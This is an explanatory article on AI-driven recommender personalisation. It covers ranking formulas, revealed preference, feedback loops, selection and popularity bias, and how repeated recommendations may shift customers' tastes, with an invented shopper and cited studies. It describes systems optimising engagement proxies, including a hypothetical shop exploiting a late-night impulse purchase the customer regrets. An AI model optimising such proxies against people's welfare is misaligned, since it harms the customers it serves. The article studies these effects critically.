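# AI-driven personalisation and customer preferences: feedback loops, engagement and welfare

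## What is AI-driven personalisation, and where can it fall short?

AI-driven personalisation is the use of machine learning to choose what a company shows, offers or says to each customer. Online shops use it to choose the products on a home page, streaming services to select rows of films, social networks to order posts, and conversational assistants to tailor their replies. A personalisation system is the software that makes these choices, using data about the customer and other people. The most common kind is the recommender system, which picks a few items from a catalogue too large for anyone to read through.

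*AI and Personalization*, a review of the marketing literature by Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan, defines a personalised policy as a function π: X → W, where X is what a company knows about a customer and W is the set of actions it could take. The policy assigns each customer one action, and the company looks for the policy that maximises E[Y | X, W], the expected value of the outcome Y that it wants. A uniform policy, such as the same discount for everybody, ignores X. The company chooses Y, which might be clicks, sales or profit, and the definition doesn't require Y to be good for the customer.

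### One customer, one cycle

Ines is an invented customer of an invented online shop that works like real ones. She hikes and bakes. She has bought a camping stove and a rucksack from the shop and has clicked on many tents there. She has always bought her baking equipment elsewhere, so the shop's only record of her interest in baking is one brief look at a bread tin.

When Ines opens the home page, the system first cuts a catalogue of millions of items down to a few thousand candidates, a step called retrieval. Several retrieval channels run side by side, each with a quota. On one part of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, the default quota is 800 items for a channel that finds products similar to those in the customer's history, and 300 for a channel that represents the customer as several distinct interests (MARS Team, 2026, *MARS Technical Report*). Most of the candidates retrieved for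 Ines are outdoor equipment, but one is a bread tin.

Ranking comes next. A ranking model can afford to be more precise than a retrieval model because it has fewer items to deal with and more information about each. *OneMall* (2026), which describes the shopping system of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, explains that retrieval there uses features of the customer and features of the item, while ranking adds features that join the two, such as the customer's recent clicks on items with the same tag. From these the model predicts how likely the customer is to take each of several actions, and a formula fuses the predictions into one score. Taobao's default formula at this stage is

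score = (chance of a click)^1.13 × (chance of a purchase after a click)^1.00 × (price)^0.10.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, with weights 1.13, 1.00 and 0.10. Doubling the predicted chance of a click more than doubles the score, while doubling the price raises it by about 7%. Here is how three of Ines's candidates would fare, with invented predictions:

| Product | Chance of a click | Chance of purchase after a click | Price | Score × 1,000 | Expected sales value per showing |
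|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlamp | 8% | 5% | £40 | 4.17 | £0.16 |
| Tent | 5% | 3% | £200 | 1.73 | £0.30 |
| Bread tin | 2% | 6% | £25 | 1.00 | £0.03 |

The headlamp ranks first. If the shop had ranked by expected sales value (price times the probability of a purchase), the tent would have come first on the same predictions. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) lists purchase probability and expected sales value as the usual criteria in shops, expected session length or in-game purchases in games, and a mixture of predicted reactions in social feeds. The social network X, for instance, orders posts in its feed by a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

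Some systems then re-rank the list as a whole, for example to add variety, and the top items go on the screen. The items a customer sees are called her exposure, and they are a tiny part of what exists. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) describes the "similar items" strip at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer with more than 25 million products. The strip holds up to 16 products, and an ordinary desktop screen shows four and a half of them before the customer scrolls.

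Ines clicks on the headlamp, adds it to her basket and buys it. She scrolls past the tent and never sees the bread tin, which is too far down the list. The shop logs all this as implicit feedback, meaning behaviour it can record without asking the customer anything, unlike explicit feedback such as a star rating. To train a model on the log, engineers must turn each action into a number. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) describes a search system at the American retailer Target that uses a weighted sum of purchases, basket additions and clicks, and gives a view without a click a weight of zero.

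Taobao's engineers retrain a model every day on the latest two months of logs to estimate how a customer will respond to a whole list of recommendations. The model is good but imperfect. Given one showing that led to a click and one that did not, it gives the first a higher probability of a click about 76% of the time. After the retraining, Ines's headlamp is part of the data, and the next page she opens will reflect it. In this feedback loop, recommendations affect behaviour, behaviour becomes training data, and the data determine the next recommendations.

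### Choices as evidence of what people want

The shop infers Ines's preferences, meaning her dispositions to favour one thing over another, from what she does, without ever asking her what she would like. This inference rests on the economic theory of revealed preference. As *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) recounts, the theory goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938 and treats a choice of one option over another as a sign that the chooser prefers it. The alternative is to ask people what they prefer, which yields stated preferences.

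Companies rely on revealed preference for practical reasons. Clicks are plentiful, predict behaviour well and take no extra effort from the customer, whereas a request for a rating interrupts her. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has largely abandoned systems that use ratings because they were less effective at predicting behaviour. That test is somewhat circular, since predicting future behaviour naturally favours data on past behaviour. A rating could be a better guide to what a customer values and still predict her behaviour less accurately.

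Some choices reveal a customer's preferences better than others. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) point out that customers usually buy a product before using it, and that many confirmed buyers later leave one- and two-star reviews. The absence of a click is even weaker evidence, because the customer may not have noticed the item. Choices also depend on the options available. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, which are choices among the options a person notices, from considered preferences, which are the choices she would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) observes that customers often know too little of a catalogue to have settled preferences, and that they form them partly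 by using the recommender.

Behaviour is still useful evidence. If Ines compares six headlamps over a week and buys one, the shop learns something real about her. If she pauses for two seconds over a video, the platform learns much less, and pauses are far more common than purchases. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals, especially high-volume ones, mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them picks up more of a person's reactive side than their reflective side.

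Engagement and welfare also depend on this distinction. Engagement is recorded use, such as clicks, plays, purchases, watch time and return visits. Welfare is how well off the customer is, though accounts differ on whether that means satisfaction, considered preferences or something else. A company can measure engagement but cannot observe welfare directly, so it uses engagement as a proxy. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), some of whose authors work on large commercial recommenders, acknowledges that designers choose engagement signals as indicators of value knowing that the match will be incomplete.

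### What personalisation does well

The proxy is good enough to have made personalisation very useful. Personalisation mainly helps people find suitable things with less time and effort, including things they would otherwise have missed. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, credit recommendations with about 80% of the 97 billion hours that people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026, although the 80% figure comes from a 2015 paper.

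Even if recommendations account for a large share of viewing, they may add little, since people might have found the same films anyway. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) examined this with a statistical model of the choices of two million Netflix customers. They estimate that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix replaced its system with a list based on popularity, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. They also examined why customers who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than an average customer would be without the recommendation. About 51% of this gap exists because the first group was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% comes from targeting, because a recommendation has a bigger effect on the people Netflix picks for it than on the average customer. Only 7%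 comes from simply showing someone the title, so the system does more than promote whatever it displays. These figures measure engagement, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

Evidence from shops comes closer to measuring welfare. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* draws on a randomised experiment in which a large online retailer replaced a uniform bestseller list with personalised rankings. Customers searched and bought more. The study then used a model of search to infer the algorithm's objective. It found that the algorithm gave some weight to profitability but still substantially raised consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay. Consumer surplus is estimated from customers' choices, so the result depends on the assumption of revealed preference, but it is evidence that personalisation can benefit both a shop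 and its customers.

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Alibaba that removed all personal data from the home-page recommendations of 555,800 customers. Clicks, browsing and sales dropped sharply, and recommendations were concentrated on fewer products. Harvard Business Review (2024) reported an 81% fall in purchases. Because the experiment removed all the data at once, it measures the value of having some personal data, but not how much the last and most intrusive piece adds.

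### Mechanism limits and goal limits

Personalisation can fall short in its mechanism or its goal, which are two parts of the definition above. A mechanism limit concerns what the loop can learn and what side effects it has on the customer. A goal limit concerns Y, the outcome the company has set the system to maximise.

The bread tin is an example of a mechanism limit. Ines would have been glad of it, but it never appeared on her screen, so she could not click on it and the log gained nothing that would raise its score next time. This would happen even if the shop had the best intentions towards her, because the data contain no responses to items that customers do not see. Side effects are harder to spot. Adomavicius and colleagues describe studies in which a system displayed a predicted rating that the researchers had artificially raised or lowered. After consuming the item, people gave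 ratings that leaned the same way. The system had influenced the answers that engineers would use to check its predictions. With repetition, recommendations may also change customers' tastes, which is difficult to detect from the log alone. When predictions improve, the system may have learned about its customers, they may have changed, or it may have trained them to behave in ways that serve its objective.

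Suppose every prediction about Ines is correct, including those for items she has never seen, and nothing the shop shows her affects her tastes. The model predicts that she will buy a second headlamp if she sees it at eleven at night with a countdown clock next to the price. The shop shows it to her then, and she buys it. By morning she regrets it, as she would have said the day before if asked. More data would only make the system better at finding such moments, because the fault lies in the choice of Y, which counts orders but not regret. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models the gap between the enrichment users genuinely want and the temptation that also drives their behaviour, and concludes that a recommender optimising engagement cannot reliably deliver enrichment.

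The choice of Y matters a great deal even when the company considers only its own interests. Weiss and colleagues trained three versions of the Digitec Galaxus ranking model, identical except that one predicted clicks, one basket additions and one orders, and compared them in a twelve-day test. The version trained on orders raised sales value more than five times as much as the version trained on clicks, and the change took only a few lines of code. These are all commercial measures, though, and the test did not examine whether customers were happier with what they bought.

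The two limits can also reinforce each other. Weiss and colleagues note that clicks are a popular target partly because they are plentiful, while purchases are rare and therefore harder to learn from. Data on a customer's satisfaction a year later are rarer still, and they arrive too late for the next day's retraining. The goal thus tends to become whatever the mechanism can learn quickly. Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan report that the vast majority of personalisation algorithms count only immediate rewards, and they warn that such a policy can raise engagement now while driving more customers to leave later.

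## How can a system's picture of a customer narrow when the customer has not changed?

If Ines bakes as much as ever but her home page fills up with tents over the next few months, an engineer reading the shop's log might wrongly conclude that she cares only about camping. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of technical remedies, distinguishes feedback loops that change the model from loops in which people change their preferences in response to its suggestions. A loop that changes only the model can still narrow what a customer sees, by keeping things like the bread tin off her screen.

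### A log is a biased sample

To find out how badly a log misrepresents people's tastes, researchers need opinions on items that neither the people nor the system picked. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, collected such opinions from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what their station played. In 2006, 5,400 listeners who already had ratings on record each rated ten more songs, which the researchers drew at random from a set of 1,000. They gave four or five stars many times less often to the random songs than to the songs they had rated in normal use.

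The difference came from which songs had ratings, not from listeners becoming harder to please. In about 1,700 cases across the wider study, someone rated a song they had already rated in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well. But a station tended to play what its listener liked, and listeners were selective about what they rated. While 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, only 37% said so of songs they felt neutral about.

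This is selection bias, an error that arises when the way data is picked favours some answers over others. Many models rely on the assumption that ratings are "missing at random", meaning that, given the observed ratings, the chance of a rating being absent doesn't depend on what it would have been. The LaunchCast results are strong evidence against that assumption. The usual accuracy test won't expose the problem, because it uses a held-back part of the same log.

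Recommendations add their own bias. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls a model resistant to exposure bias if the ranking it eventually settles on does not depend on which items it showed along the way. Exposure bias depends on both how often an item is shown and which items it competes with. A bread tin that always appears beside best-selling headlamps will get fewer clicks than the same tin among less popular products.

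### How four showings can settle the matter

Suppose Ines would click on outdoor equipment (category A) with probability 0.5 and on baking equipment (category B) with probability 0.6. The shop doesn't know these probabilities, so it shows her each category twice and from then on always shows the one with the higher observed click rate. Researchers call this a greedy policy.

The chance that Ines clicks on neither showing of B is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The chance that she clicks at least once on A is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If her responses are independent, both happen with probability 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12. B's observed rate is then zero and A's is at least 50%. A's rate may fall later, but it cannot reach zero, because she has already clicked on A. So in 12% of cases the shop never shows her baking equipment again, although she prefers it.

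The true figure is higher, since there are other ways to get stuck. Say each category gets one click in the trial, a coin toss breaks the tie in favour of B, and she then doesn't click. B's rate drops to one in three and the shop switches to A. There is about a 38% chance that A's rate never falls as low as one in three, and this route alone adds nearly two percentage points to the figure.

A longer trial helps. With five showings of each category, the chance that B gets no clicks while A gets some is about 1%. But the better option can also lose after a middling start, and an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) asks readers to prove that this risk is at least proportional to the gap between the two options. (The bound makes sense only for trials too short to tell the options apart reliably.)

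The trap holds because a greedy system updates its estimate only for the option it shows. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) proves this by noting that the estimate for the other option does not change. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give a general test based on decoys. A decoy is a false account of the rewards that makes the wrong option look best but is accurate about that option. "A gets clicks half the time and B never does" is a decoy for Ines, because her clicks will fit it however often the shop shows her A. For any finite set of possible accounts, they prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy system that starts with one sample of each option has some chance of showing the wrong option forever. If there is no decoy, the system's total losses grow only logarithmically with time.

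Decoys disappear when responses to one option reveal enough about the others. If the shop knew that Ines's click rates for A and B added up to 1.1, it could work out from A's rate of 0.5 that B's was 0.6. Slivkins and colleagues also show that greedy systems can succeed when customers are varied enough and a simple linear rule links their characteristics to their responses. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that with many options and a short time to choose among them, a greedy system gets some "free" exploration and can do well, presumably because it soon replaces a favourite that performs poorly. A shop with millions of products will therefore nearly always find something Ines clicks on, though it may still miss her interest in baking.

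### What a little exploration changes

Exploration means showing items the system is unsure about to learn how the customer responds. Suppose the shop shows Ines its lower-rated category once in every twenty showings. In 12% of cases, B starts with no clicks from two showings. If A's rate has settled at its true value of 0.5, B needs 15 more showings on average to overtake it, which takes about 300 showings altogether. That could take a few days on a video feed but years in a shop that sells camping stoves.

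Exploration keeps Ines's long-run click rate slightly below the ideal 0.6, because the shop still shows A one time in twenty after it has learned that B is better. Her rate is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.595. The greedy shop does worse on average because it gets stuck at 0.5 at least 12% of the time, so its long-run average is at most 0.588.

Exploration comes out ahead in this calculation, but Slivkins and colleagues list reasons why companies hold back. The customer who sees the uncertain item bears the downside, while later customers get most of the benefit. Exploration also complicates the engineering, and a platform can't make people try things. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) supports exploration when a system is very unsure what someone will engage with, because varied content then both improves learning and spreads exposure more fairly. How well exploration works as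 a remedy in practice is a separate question.

### Popular products and majority tastes

Real systems pool data across customers, so if many hikers also buy bread tins, the shop may show Ines one without any deliberate exploration. But pooling helps her only if her combination of tastes is common, and it introduces popularity bias, which *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) describes as recommending popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. The bias arises because a few items already account for most of the data and the recommender then amplifies the imbalance.

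Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, use a simple model to show how amplification can occur while tastes stay fixed. Without a recommendation, each customer buys one of two products, white with probability p or black otherwise. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. The probability that the next customer buys white is therefore p(1 − r) + r when white leads and p(1 − r) when it trails.

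With p = 0.55 and r = 0.75, white ends up with either 89% or 14% of sales, depending on early luck. If black wins, the sales record makes black look like the clear favourite of people who mildly prefer white. The result depends heavily on r. At r = 0.05, white always wins, and its share rises only from 55% to about 57%.

Customers with unusual tastes may also leave and take their future data with them. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, model a majority group and a niche group whose preferences never change. The system guesses each visitor's group from a profile. A correct guess makes members of that group more likely to visit, a wrong guess makes them less likely, and the system keeps retraining on whoever turns up. When both groups visit equally often, the system heads towards losing every niche user and keeping the majority if the majority's share of users exceeds

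p* = N / (N + O).

N is the squared length of the niche group's average profile, and O is the overlap (inner product) between the two groups' average profiles, both rescaled for the spread of the data. The formula applies when O is positive. If O is half of N, the threshold is two-thirds. As niche users visit less, O counts for more and the threshold tends to drop, which makes their departure harder to reverse.

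Shashidhar and colleagues compared the model with about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service and found that listeners with niche tastes left at a disproportionate rate. This fits the model, but those listeners might also have left because the catalogue had little for them. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists unequal service to people with different tastes and threats to long-term satisfaction and retention among the documented harms of popularity bias.

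### Retraining on the system's own output

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that trains repeatedly on responses to its own recommendations. They began with a million film ratings from 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked from the lists, favouring films near the top, and the researchers added the picks to the users' profiles and retrained the algorithm. All three algorithms recommended increasingly popular films, and together the lists covered less of the catalogue.

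Their explanation is one line of algebra. Suppose the log holds D ratings, the recommended films are more popular than the average film in the log by θ, and users add K picks from the recommendations. The average popularity in the log then rises by Kθ / (D + K). With 900 ratings in the log and 100 new picks, the average moves a tenth of the way towards that of the recommendations, and the next model trains on the updated log. The derivation assumes that θ is positive, so it explains how a bias towards popular films accumulates but not where it came from.

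The simulated users' profiles also drifted away from their original mix of genres. Mansoury and colleagues say explicitly that the system's representation of people's preferences changed, not the preferences themselves. Tastes could not change in the simulation, since users choose by an item's position in the list. Women made up 28% of users, and their profiles drifted further than men's, towards the genre mix of the mostly male population. An analyst with only the log would have wrongly reported that women's tastes were converging on men's.

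The simulation probably exaggerates the speed of this drift, because its users never find films outside the recommendations. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran a similar test in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, with users picking at random from a list of 30. As the algorithms were retrained, some lost diversity and grew more biased towards popular items, but others did not.

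### Individual and collective diversity

A recommender can broaden what each customer buys while narrowing what customers buy as a group. For example, four people might each buy only their own favourite product until a recommender leads them all to buy the same bestseller as well. Each person now buys two products instead of one, but the bestseller makes up half of all sales. Fleder and Hosanagar described this possibility in 2008 to explain why shoppers credit recommenders with discoveries even as sales become more concentrated.

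*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a two-week experiment with 1.1 million visitors to a large retailer's Canadian website. Some visitors saw a panel of items that "people who purchased this item also purchased", others saw a similar panel based on views, and a control group saw no recommendations. Both panels concentrated sales on fewer product categories. Niche products sold more, but sales of popular products grew faster. The diversity of what individuals bought did not clearly fall, but most buyers bought only one item, so there was little diversity to measure.

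*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment on Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations raised listening by 29%. They cut the diversity of each person's listening by 11.5% but raised collective diversity, measured across all users, by 6%. Part of the explanation is probably that the control group saw podcasts popular with people of the same demographic group. Fleder and Hosanagar had pointed out that a recommender can increase collective diversity if it replaces a bestseller list, but reduce it if there was no such list before.

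The choice of measure matters too. Researchers often use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few. Lee and Hosanagar calculate each customer's Gini over everything the shop sells, while others count only the items the customer has already consumed. The two versions can disagree, as they do for these invented listeners on a service with 100 artists:

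| Plays | Gini over artists played | Gini over all 100 artists |
|---|---|---|
| One artist, 20 times | 0 | 0.990 |
| Four artists, 5 times each | 0 | 0.960 |
| Four artists: 17, 1, 1 and 1 times | 0.60 | 0.984 |
| Four artists 5 times each, and a new one once | 0.15 | 0.958 |

If a diversity measure includes only the artists a listener has played, someone who plays a single artist looks perfectly diverse, and someone who tries a new artist looks less diverse than before.

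### Two simulated years

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, argue that much of the puzzle comes from looking at a single moment. They simulated a shop using purchase histories that American Amazon customers volunteered (1,021 people and 1,448 items after filtering), and a music service using listening histories from Last.fm (366 people and 9,254 artists). Each simulation started with a period of real data and then ran for two years, with simulated customers choosing as many items each day as their real counterparts had.

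The researchers set the adoption rate, the probability that a choice comes from the recommender's list of 20 items, at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Customers made the remaining choices themselves. Every month, the researchers retrained the recommender on the accumulated choices, and they repeated the process for eight algorithms. They measured individual diversity by the average Gini coefficient over the items each person had already consumed, and collective diversity by a Gini coefficient over total consumption of every item.

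At the end of the two years, higher adoption was associated with greater individual diversity, strongly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon. Collective diversity on Amazon generally fell as adoption rose. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Coffee purchases were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. Collective changes on Last.fm were small. Under SpectralCF, Last.fm listeners mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew rather than discovering new ones.

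Individual diversity, however, fell steadily from month to month at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume.

However, individual diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when no customer ever took a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused that fall. The simulated customers' own choices are one likely cause. When they choose for themselves, 40% of their options are globally popular items, 40% come from their own history and only 20% are unfamiliar. The formula for their choices also gives popularity more weight as a customer's own Gini rises, so concentrated consumption leads to further concentration even without a recommender. The diversity measure may also contribute. If the counts accumulate over the two years, as the definition suggests, old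 favourites keep gaining plays while each new discovery starts at one.

Diversity fell even at full adoption, where the choice model plays no part, so a decline can accompany recommendations and retraining without that model. But the decline followed a similar path at every adoption rate, which points to a shared cause such as the accumulating counts. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing customers who use it with customers who don't at the same date. Barlacchi and colleagues consider this end-of-run comparison misleading, but it shows that individual consumption is more even with the recommender than without it. On this evidence, the recommender explains little of the decline in individual diversity. Testing the feedback loop itself would require comparing a recommender that retrains every month with one that never retrains.

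The evidence that the recommender reduces diversity is stronger for collective diversity. On Amazon, purchases became concentrated faster at first when adoption of the recommender was higher, and the choice model at zero adoption cannot explain that difference.

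## How can repeated recommendations change what a customer likes?

Suppose the shop fills Ines's home page with tents for a year. She then goes into a high-street shop, sees a tent and a bread tin side by side, and picks the tent, which she wouldn't have done a year earlier. No algorithm chose those two items for her, so a mistaken estimate of her tastes can't explain her choice. If the recommendations caused the change, they produced a preference shift. Psychologists know of several ways this could happen, and of some forces that work against it.

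### Familiarity

People tend to like things more after meeting them repeatedly, even if the things themselves don't change. Robert Zajonc introduced this mere exposure effect in 1968. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) retells a story Zajonc cited about someone who attended a course at Oregon State University inside a large black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. The story illustrates the effect but doesn't prove it, since a class can warm to somebody for many reasons.

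Controlled experiments are more persuasive. Hekkert and colleagues repeatedly showed people pictures of invented but plausible products with different proportions, in an experiment that Curmei and colleagues consider relevant to recommenders. Each extra showing raised the attractiveness of a proportion by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect* reports that 24 people also preferred advertising images they had already seen to new ones.

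Repetition increases liking only up to a point. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten showings reliably increase liking, but thirty or more can reverse the gain for some kinds of stimulus. Across the literature, this rise and fall is typical of things people see but not of things they hear. In the *When twice is better than once* experiments, liking rose when other items came between the repetitions, but not when the repetitions came back to back. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* describes six experiments in which liking grew more when people mentally rehearsed what they had seen.

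The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, discusses recent work by Chow and colleagues that challenges the effect for faces. One possible explanation is a "decline effect", in which a finding shrinks as researchers test broader populations.

Much of the research also uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them, and shows the same item repeatedly. A recommender more often shows different items of the same kind, so the results apply to Ines only if seeing five tents makes a sixth, different tent more appealing.

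### Habit, reward and choice

A habit is a response that a familiar setting triggers with little thought. In a 2010 study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues, 96 volunteers each took up a new daily behaviour, such as eating fruit with lunch. Among those whose progress followed a clear curve, the behaviour took a median of 66 days (range 18 to 254) to become nearly as automatic as it ever would.

People can keep consuming something out of habit after they stop liking it. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate about the same amount whether it was fresh or stale, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. In a viewing log, a habit of letting the next episode play would look the same as a growing taste for the series. However, researchers have often failed to create habits in the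 laboratory through repetition alone, so it is unclear how easily a recommender could.

Rewards can also make a behaviour more frequent. In B. F. Skinner's experiments of the 1930s, a hungry rat that received food for pressing a button pressed it more often. This process, called operant conditioning, is well documented in animals and people. In an experiment cited by Curmei and colleagues, Fagerstrøm and colleagues varied rewards such as low prices and fast delivery at two online shops, and a significant share of participants chose according to those rewards. But a customer can choose the shop with lower prices or faster delivery without any change of taste. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that applying operant conditioning to preferences requires an extra assumption, because the theory describes only behaviour.

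Pavlovian conditioning, which pairs one thing with another, more plausibly changes liking itself. When people repeatedly see a neutral item next to a pleasant one, they come to like the neutral item moderately more on average. Researchers still dispute whether this happens when people don't notice the pairing.

People's own choices may also change their preferences. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose between two of them, and then asked them to rate the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences, but in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern can appear even if preferences don't change. Ratings are noisy, and a woman who rates two toasters equally but picks the first probably liked it slightly more all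 along, so her second rating may just be more accurate. Experiments that correct for this still find that, on average, preferences shift after a choice.

If choosing does change preferences, a recommender has some influence over them because it selects the options. Curmei and colleagues describe a related theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people adopt preferences that suit their circumstances. This includes sour grapes, where people come to like something less because they can't have it. A customer who never sees baking equipment might care less about baking for the same reason.

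### Satiation and boredom

Enjoyment also wears off, sometimes within a minute. In experiments that Curmei and colleagues review, people's ratings of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between the ten-second and one-minute marks. Ratings of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and happiness with a sticker on an everyday object fell by 4.5 points in three days. These experiments were short and measured pleasure in a single item, and someone who tires of a song can still love its genre years later.

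Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to return to a baseline after a change. In a study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, lottery winners were about as happy as other people. If tastes also return to a baseline, a customer will drift back towards her old preferences whatever the system shows her.

*The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor account that may explain why liking rises and then falls with repetition. In this account, people first warm to a stimulus as they learn that it poses no threat, and later grow bored with it. Boredom may come sooner for simple things because people learn them faster.

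Unlike familiarity, boredom makes a person want something less the more the system shows it. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations and describe the result as negative feedback.

### A push and a pull

A small model can combine these forces. Let p be the share of Ines's interest that goes to baking, with the rest going to outdoor equipment. Suppose the system knows p exactly, so that learning from biased data plays no part. It fills a share q of her page with baking equipment, where

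q = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The squares make the page more lopsided than her taste, which is roughly what happens when a system favours the items most likely to get a click. After each round, her taste moves by

a(q − p) + b(0.5 − p).

Here a measures how strongly the customer's tastes shift towards what she sees, for instance through familiarity, and b measures how strongly they shift back towards an even split, for instance through boredom.

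If Ines starts with p = 0.6, baking equipment takes up 69% of her page. With a = 0.1 and b = 0, p rises by 0.1 × (0.692 − 0.6), to about 0.609. The next page is then 71% baking equipment. After ten rounds, baking accounts for 72% of her interest, and its share passes 90% in the twenty-fourth round.

If p is above 0.5 by a small amount x, q is above 0.5 by about 2x, so the gap between her page and her taste is about x. The push adds ax and the pull subtracts bx, which leaves her taste about (1 + a − b)x from an even split. That distance grows when a exceeds b and shrinks when b exceeds a.

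A growing distance doesn't have to end in total specialisation. As p rises, the page runs out of room to become more lopsided and the pull gets stronger. When a exceeds b and p starts above 0.5, the two forces balance at

p = 0.5 + 0.5 × √((a − b) / (a + b)).

The table shows what happens when Ines starts at 60% and a is 0.1:

| Pull b | Baking's share after one round | Baking's share in the long run |
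|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.9% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 60.8% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 60.4% | 79% |
| 0.09 | 60.0% | 61% |
| 0.12 | 59.7% | 50% |

After one round, the largest and smallest shares are just over one percentage point apart. In the long run, one customer has lost all interest in camping and another has no favourite.

How the system fills the page also matters. If it shows items in proportion to her taste, then q = p and the push is zero, however impressionable she is. With b = 0, her taste stays at 60%.

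This result assumes that each page holds enough items to match the proportions closely. Suppose instead that the system shows one item per round, with a 60% chance that it comes from baking, and updates that chance as her taste changes. Her taste still doesn't drift on average, but random changes add up until she likes only one category, which is baking 60% of the time. A rule that causes no drift on average can therefore still leave each customer with a single interest.

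### Models that predict runaway

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies loops in which a person's interests move ever further from where they began. In the simplest case, interest changes at each step by a constant k times its current level. It moves away from its starting point without limit if k is positive and settles if k is between −2 and 0. Near an even split, Ines's taste follows the same rule with k = a − b.

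Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object to two assumptions in that analysis: that the system recommends every item infinitely often, and that a response to one item reveals nothing about similar items. They model matrix factorisation, a common technique that represents each customer and each item as a list of numbers. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get a score, which it converts into a predicted chance that the customer will like the item. The system is more likely to recommend items with higher scores.

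The main assumption is that a customer's real chance of liking an item is higher than the system predicts when the item's score is positive, and lower when it is negative. The gap depends on the score and the customer's sensitivity. For example, with a score of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance, but the real chance is 79%. Because the customer likes the item more often than predicted, the system raises its estimate. Under the assumption, a higher estimate also raises the real chance, so the customer comes to like the item even more.

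Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the catalogue is varied enough, this process can stop changing only when the estimated preferences are all zero. From any other starting point, the overall size of the numbers in the customer's list grows at every step. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the chance of liking an item moved towards either 0 or 1. The more strongly the system favoured high scores, the faster its recommendations narrowed.

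Curmei and colleagues point out that in this model the system's estimates directly affect the customer's true preferences, which may not be how recommendations work. Ines can react to a tent on her page, but not to a number in the shop's database. Curmei and colleagues also find it implausible that interest grows without limit in Jiang and colleagues' model.

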